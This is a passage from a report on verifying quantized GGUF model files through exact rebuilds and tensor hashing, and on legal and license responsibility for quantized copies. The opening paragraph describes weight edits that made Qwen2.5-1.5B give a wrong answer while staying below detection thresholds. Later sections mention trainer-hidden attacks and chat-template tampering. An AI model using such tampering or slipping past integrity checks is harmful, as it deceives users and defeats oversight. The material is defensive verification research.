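Liu and Tsai tested a stricter check, which compares the suspect build with an untampered build of the same type rather than with the original. Ordinary rounding error cancels out, so tampering should be easier to see. They still made Qwen2.5-1.5B complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", using small edits to the weights for one token that stayed below all their detection limits. The same method worked on a second prompt but failed on a third. They concluded that verifiers should look for an exact match.

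### Rebuilding the file

To check a published build, someone downloads the signed original, repeats the conversion and sees whether the result matches the build exactly. Software projects already do this with compiled programs. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which over 96% of the packages in one Debian release were identical when volunteers rebuilt them under different conditions.

To see whether the same thing is possible for GGUF files, they examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no model weights in GGUF format, which left 198. For 148 of these, the full-precision weights and any importance matrix were publicly available, but no repository recorded everything needed for a rebuild. Only 19 model pages named the llama.cpp release, and none named the compiler or the type of processor.

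The 0 out of 198 result overstates the problem, because a rebuilder can also guess the missing details and check whether the files match. Liu and Tsai tried this with four Qwen repositories in their sample and one for IBM's Granite, all from bartowski, who discloses more than most uploaders. The table shows some of their results on an x86 processor, the usual type in PCs. A model's weights are stored in large arrays called tensors, and a rebuild succeeds only if every tensor is identical to the original.

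| Published build | Tensors | Identical using the model page alone | Identical after copying the type of each tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, Q4_K_M | 363 | 263 | 363 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | Not needed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | Not needed |

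Across the four Qwen models, they reproduced seven of the eight files they tried. Three of the seven were Q4_K_M files among the 198 that the survey had scored, so someone willing to guess can reproduce at least three of the 198. They tried only four repositories from the survey, so the real number could be much higher.

### What has to stay the same

Most of the rebuilds failed until Liu and Tsai matched several details that uploaders seldom publish.

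bartowski's Q4_K_M file for Qwen2.5-7B follows llama.cpp's standard Q4_K_M settings, but the Q4_K_M files for Qwen3.5 and Granite don't. In the Qwen3.5 files, some tensors stay at 32 bits and others use 5, 6 or 8 bits. Anyone can read the tensor types from the finished file, but not from the name "Q4_K_M". bartowski published 23 kinds of build for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Liu and Tsai reproduced none of them from the name alone, but reproduced all 23 after copying the tensor types.

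Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third with one rounding step instead of two, and a program may or may not use this feature depending on how it was compiled. The same feature made one of the helicopter weight estimators differ from its original. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to calculate 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. With two rounding steps, the product 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the answer is 0. With one, the answer is 0.0001. When llama.cpp searches for the best scale for a block of weights, a difference like this can change which of two almost equally good scales it picks, and that changes the stored values.

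Liu and Tsai used the standard settings to quantize the same 16-bit file on an Apple computer with an ARM processor and on an x86 computer. For three of the four quantization types they tried, including Q4_K_M, the resulting files differed between the two computers. Only the Q8_0 files matched. Turning off the combined operation when compiling llama.cpp made the files identical for all four types. It had almost no effect on quality, with a perplexity of 10.750 compared with 10.744. A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp, submitted in July 2026, was still open in September.

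Liu and Tsai failed to reproduce only one of the eight Qwen files, the Q4_K_M build of Qwen2.5-7B. It came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts its code to the exact processor it is compiled on. They tried six configurations, and the best reproduced only about half of the file's tensors.

The quantizer has to publish the importance matrix itself, not just the sample text used to compute it, and include the matrix's hash in the build record. Liu and Tsai recomputed the matrix for Qwen3.5-0.8B from the text that bartowski linked to, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the build's 335 tensors.

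Conversions with llama.cpp are reproducible under the right conditions. Liu and Tsai repeated 16 configurations on one computer with one copy of the program, and each gave an identical result every time. Files made on different computers can also be identical, with small exceptions, if everyone uses the same release, recipe, importance matrix and compiler setting. On the ARM computer, two Q8_0 files had a single tensor that differed because the processors stored blocks of zeros differently, although the weights had the same values.

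These results are for quantization on CPUs. Liu and Tsai didn't test GPTQ or AWQ, which usually run on GPUs, where the order of calculations can vary. They suggest that such methods may need protected hardware that signs a statement about which program it ran.

### Comparing the files

The rebuilder shouldn't compare hashes of whole GGUF files, which can differ even when the tensors match, because llama.cpp records in the metadata where the importance matrix was stored on the quantizer's computer. A tool described in Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026) can hash the tensors separately, but those hashes don't cover the chat template, which is also metadata. Liu and Tsai took the template from the published file, so their rebuilds couldn't have revealed a hidden instruction in it. A rebuilder has to compare the template with the developer's separately.

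It's tempting to accept a near match, because honest builds from different computers differ in only a fraction of a percent of their weights. However, a verifier who allows for every environment that Liu and Tsai tested at a known release would also have to allow about two million one-step changes, spread evenly through a 1.5-billion-weight model. Checking a random sample of the file has a similar problem. If someone has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks, checking *k* blocks at random finds at least one of them with a probability of at least

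$$1 - e^{-km/N}$$

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If 100 of them are bad, the verifier needs to check about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one is bad, the verifier has to check 95% of the file for the same chance.

Most users will never rebuild a quantized file, and they don't need to. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders publish signed results in a public log, where one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a mismatch. A developer that makes its own builds could help by publishing the whole build process. IBM already does much of this for Granite. Its *gguf* repository contains the automated process that converts, tests and uploads the files.

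### Origin, integrity and behaviour

The table shows which problems each kind of check can reveal, assuming that the user knows whose signature to expect.

| Problem | Quantizer's signature | Rebuild from the signed original |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the build after the quantizer signed it | Revealed | Revealed |
| The quantizer altered the weights | Missed | Revealed |
| The quantizer altered the chat template | Missed | Revealed only by a separate comparison |
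| The trainer hid an attack in the checkpoint | Missed | Missed |
| Ordinary rounding weakened the model's refusals | Missed | Missed |

The last two rows are about behaviour, which neither check measures, so an exact rebuild would reproduce both problems. A quantizer might also choose a harmful importance matrix, and the record would show which matrix they used but not whether it was a good choice.

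Signatures can still make safety tests more useful. Besides claims about origin and integrity, CoSAI describes signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a benchmark. A hub could sign a statement that a build with a particular hash, run with a named template and runtime, refused 94% of a set of harmful prompts. Users would still have to trust the hub's testing, but they would know the result was for the exact file they had.

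Reproducible conversion would also reduce the number of tests needed. If publishers agreed on a recipe, an importance matrix and a compiler setting, their Q4_K_M builds of the same model could have identical weights. One test could then cover them all, as long as the template and runtime were also the same.

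## Legal and license responsibility for quantized copies

Suppose a company builds a customer-service chatbot on a volunteer's Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.1-8B, and the chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice that the 16-bit original would have refused to give. Meta trained the model, the volunteer quantized it, Hugging Face distributed the file and the company offered the chatbot to the public. A signed build record could help show where the fault arose, but it doesn't settle who is legally responsible. In the European Union, the AI Act determines who must meet regulators' documentation and testing requirements, while product liability law determines who compensates an injured person. The model's license also sets terms between Meta and anyone who uses or redistributes its weights.

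### Providers and modifiers under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. The model can be free, but it has to be supplied as part of a commercial activity. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to a hub is the provider, and the hub is not. A volunteer with no commercial purpose is probably not a provider either, though that would be harder to argue for a company that publishes builds to promote its software.

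Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation is simple. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, and the guidelines approximate training compute as six operations per weight per token:

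$$C \approx 6PD = 6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which is the threshold. Running text through a model without training it takes about two operations per weight per token, so one calibration pass over a million tokens uses 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about one 15-millionth of the threshold. The calibration pass might not count at all, because for a model of this size the guidelines include only computation that directly contributes to changing the weights. Quantization-aware training would count, but would take about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

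If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The calibration pass uses about one two-millionth of that.

The amount of computation used to quantize a model is a poor measure of the effect on its safety. Kadadekar's worst build took little computation to make but lost most of its refusals. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the threshold can miss changes that take little computation but substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. The threshold is indicative under the guidelines, which require a case-by-case assessment, so a regulator could in principle treat a badly altered build as a new model. But in an FAQ, the European Commission describes the threshold more rigidly and says modifiers become providers only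 in exceptional circumstances.

Researchers have proposed tests that look at behaviour. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) proposes combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification adds or amplifies risks. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests measuring behavioural change. One approach it discusses is comparing a model's individual answers before and after modification. For quantized copies, such a test would need to allow for the harmless variation that even 8-bit builds show.

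### How the guidelines classify a quantized version

The guidelines mention quantization by name in only one relevant place, a list of techniques a provider may use while developing a model. They treat any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so Google's own 4-bit Gemma files count as the same model as the 16-bit version. The guidelines add that "different considerations apply" when another actor modifies the model, and in that case the one-third test applies.

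The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring anyone who assesses a quantized or distilled version of a model to count the computation that went into the original, so that the smaller version remains a general-purpose model. This can't be right for distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, because the guidelines expressly exclude the computation used to train the larger model. It is more plausible for quantization, because the guidelines count the original training when a new model incorporates existing weights, and a quantized file is little more than a rounded copy of existing weights. But the guidelines don't directly say that this rule applies to quantization.

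Even on that reading, the volunteer doesn't automatically become the provider. The original developer can remain the only provider of a quantized copy that counts as a general-purpose model.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modified model when the change falls below the threshold. The law firm infers that the original provider remains responsible, except possibly when the modifier releases the model under their own name or trademark. It is unclear how this exception would apply to a typical GGUF upload, which appears under the volunteer's account name but keeps the developer's name for the model.

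Legal scholars have written little about people who only quantize models. The table of modifications in Hacker and Holweg lists techniques from prompting to distillation, but not quantization. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the value chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and a volunteer who runs a conversion command doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

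### What changed in 2026

The one-third test appears not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The law firm gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the European Commission lists them as published on 18 July 2025, and the criteria the firm describes match the 2025 text.

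Enforcement changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office has also published an FAQ that covers modified models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, obligations under the FAQ may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system.

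The company that deploys the chatbot has separate duties, because the Act also regulates AI systems built on models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system repurposed for a high-risk use, which can bring new obligations. If the company used its chatbot to screen job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027, whatever the precision of the weights. According to Mayer Brown, under draft guidance from May 2026, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses will be treated as intending them.

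### Does the original developer have to test other people's builds?

Under the EU AI Act, only providers of models with systemic risk have a legal duty to run safety evaluations. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama-3.1-8B used about one-fourteenth of that amount, so unless the Commission designates it individually, Meta has no duty under these rules to evaluate even the 16-bit version. Because Meta released the model before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to meet the ordinary documentation duties.

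Providers of larger models must assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which under the guidelines includes its use as well as its development. This doesn't require them to test every volunteer's file. However, the guidelines justify shifting duties to large-scale modifiers partly on the ground that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such modifications will change the risk. By the same logic, the original provider should consider modifications it can foresee, including conversion to 4 bits, which is one of the most predictable changes to an open-weight model.

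The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show compliance, supports a similar reading. Under its safety chapter, signatories should make their safeguards robust against pressures such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. Suggested ways to monitor a model after release include watching software repositories and supporting community evaluations. A signatory that releases open weights would have good reason to test a few standard quantized builds, but the Code does not require testing each file on Hugging Face. Orrick also quotes a documentation commitment to record relevant changes, including "updated versions of the same model". This most naturally covers the developer's own builds.

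A developer could try to learn about other builds by requiring licensees to report modifications and accept audits, as Orrick suggests. But a developer that releases open weights often doesn't know who its licensees are, and such contract terms could make it lose the Act's exemption for open-source models.

### What the licenses require

Volunteers can usually publish quantized copies legally, but the conditions depend on the license. The table compares Meta's Llama 3.1 license, the Apache 2.0 license that OpenAI uses for gpt-oss, and Moonshot's modified MIT license for Kimi K2.

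| | Llama 3.1 Community License | Apache 2.0 | Kimi K2's modified MIT license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a quantized copy | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Notices | Include the agreement and Meta's attribution notice | Include the license and existing notices, and state that the files have changed | Include the copyright and permission notice |
| Naming | Display "Built with Llama"; new models made with Llama need names that begin with "Llama" | No general right to use the licensor's trademarks | Very large commercial products must display "Kimi K2" |
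| Use limits | An acceptable use policy; the largest companies need a separate license | None | None |
| Warranty | None, and the licensee indemnifies Meta against third-party claims | None | None |

Meta's extra license applies to companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out. Moonshot's naming rule applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

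Apache 2.0 fits quantization well. It distinguishes a work's "source" form from its "object" form, which includes anything that results from mechanical transformation. That definition was written with compiled code in mind, but a GGUF file made from 16-bit weights arguably meets it. The license allows redistribution in both forms and requires modified files to carry a prominent notice of the change, which a quantizer could put in the GGUF metadata.

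None of these licenses requires the quantizer to check that the copy still refuses harmful requests. Meta's acceptable use policy restricts what people do with the model, so someone could comply with it while distributing a build that refuses much less often. Meta's warranty terms also disclaim responsibility for the original model, and the volunteer who quantizes it normally passes on the same terms to the people who download the copy.

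The license also affects the developer's duties under the AI Act. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission, a license doesn't qualify for this exemption if it requires additional licensing above a certain number of users, as Meta's appears to do above 700 million. Moonshot's license is harder to classify, because its scale threshold triggers only an attribution requirement and the Commission's guidelines permit attribution.

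Evidence on license compliance is limited and not encouraging. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that derived models often moved from restrictive licenses to more permissive ones, in many cases against the original terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of transitions from a model to an application dropped restrictive clauses. Neither result is specific to quantized files, for which the evidence is mostly individual cases, such as uploaders' disagreement over whether the license for MiniMax-M2.7 allowed commercial use.

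It is uncertain how far a developer could enforce a model's license terms on quantized copies. No court appears to have decided whether copyright protects model weights, which come from an automated process, or whether a quantized copy is a derivative work. If copyright doesn't apply, a developer would have to rely on contract law, and someone who downloaded a copy from a volunteer might never have agreed to the contract.

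### Product liability in the European Union

The guidelines on the AI Act don't cover liability, which has its own law. A new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, so an "as is" clause in the license would not protect it.

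The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion should normally cover a hobbyist who uploads GGUF files of an Apache-licensed model. If a company builds such a file into a commercial product, the injured person can claim against the company. The company is therefore the most likely defendant in the chatbot example, even if it never modified the weights.

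The exclusion is less certain for a commercial uploader, or for files under a license as restrictive as Meta's. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity, even if no one pays for it. Courts would have to decide whether sponsorship, or free builds that advertise a paid service, also count.

A commercial quantizer could become liable as a manufacturer by making a "substantial modification". Where product safety rules don't set their own threshold, a change is substantial under the Directive if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment hadn't foreseen, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Q4_K_M conversion often wouldn't qualify, because developers know that people will do it. A 2-bit build that has lost most of its refusals is more likely to qualify.

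Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a new manufacturer under the Directive. This would make the rules more predictable. But if computation were the only test, quantizers would almost never count as manufacturers, however dangerous their builds. The test Hacker and Holweg propose would avoid that result because it also includes added risk.

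They also suggest keeping the base model so that investigators can rerun it and see whether the harmful output came from the original or from the modification. If the base model behaves well under standard tests, they consider it reasonable to fault the party that customised it. With quantized copies, after a quantization-conditioned attack, this inference would lead investigators to blame an honest quantizer for the trainer's sabotage. Even without an attack, a paired test would be better evidence than a single rerun.

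An injured person may have trouble proving any of this, so the Directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, presume a defect or a causal link. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence looks weak for refusals lost through quantization, since researchers have published on the problem for years.

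Because the Directive doesn't yet apply, no court has ruled on how it treats quantized models. Judges may have to decide whether a bare weight file is a product. The Directive covers software but not pure information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a GGUF file contains numbers that do nothing until a runtime loads them. It is also unclear whether a hub that hosts free files could count as a distributor. This could matter a great deal when the uploader is anonymous, because a distributor can be liable when nobody can identify a manufacturer.

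### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's provider rules or of the Directive. An injured person would sue under state law, usually for negligence or strict product liability. Strict liability generally applies to those in the business of selling or distributing products, so it fits a company's chatbot better than a volunteer's free upload. The injured person could in principle sue the volunteer for negligence, but would have to show that someone who gives away a converted file owes its users a duty of care.

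The closest case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed, along with a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling. The case is only a loose guide to open weights handled by several unrelated parties, because it concerned a hosted app whose operator controlled the whole system.

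Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Quantizing a model is presumably a modification, so the law would cover a volunteer as well as Meta. But it doesn't create liability by itself, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that someone else was at fault.

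If sued over a quantized file, Hugging Face would probably rely on Section 230, the federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This argument seems strong for a file that a user uploaded, but less clear for one that the hub's own conversion page produced on request, because the hub then helped to make it. No reported decision appears to address either situation, or whether a quantizer is liable for a build that refuses less often than the original.
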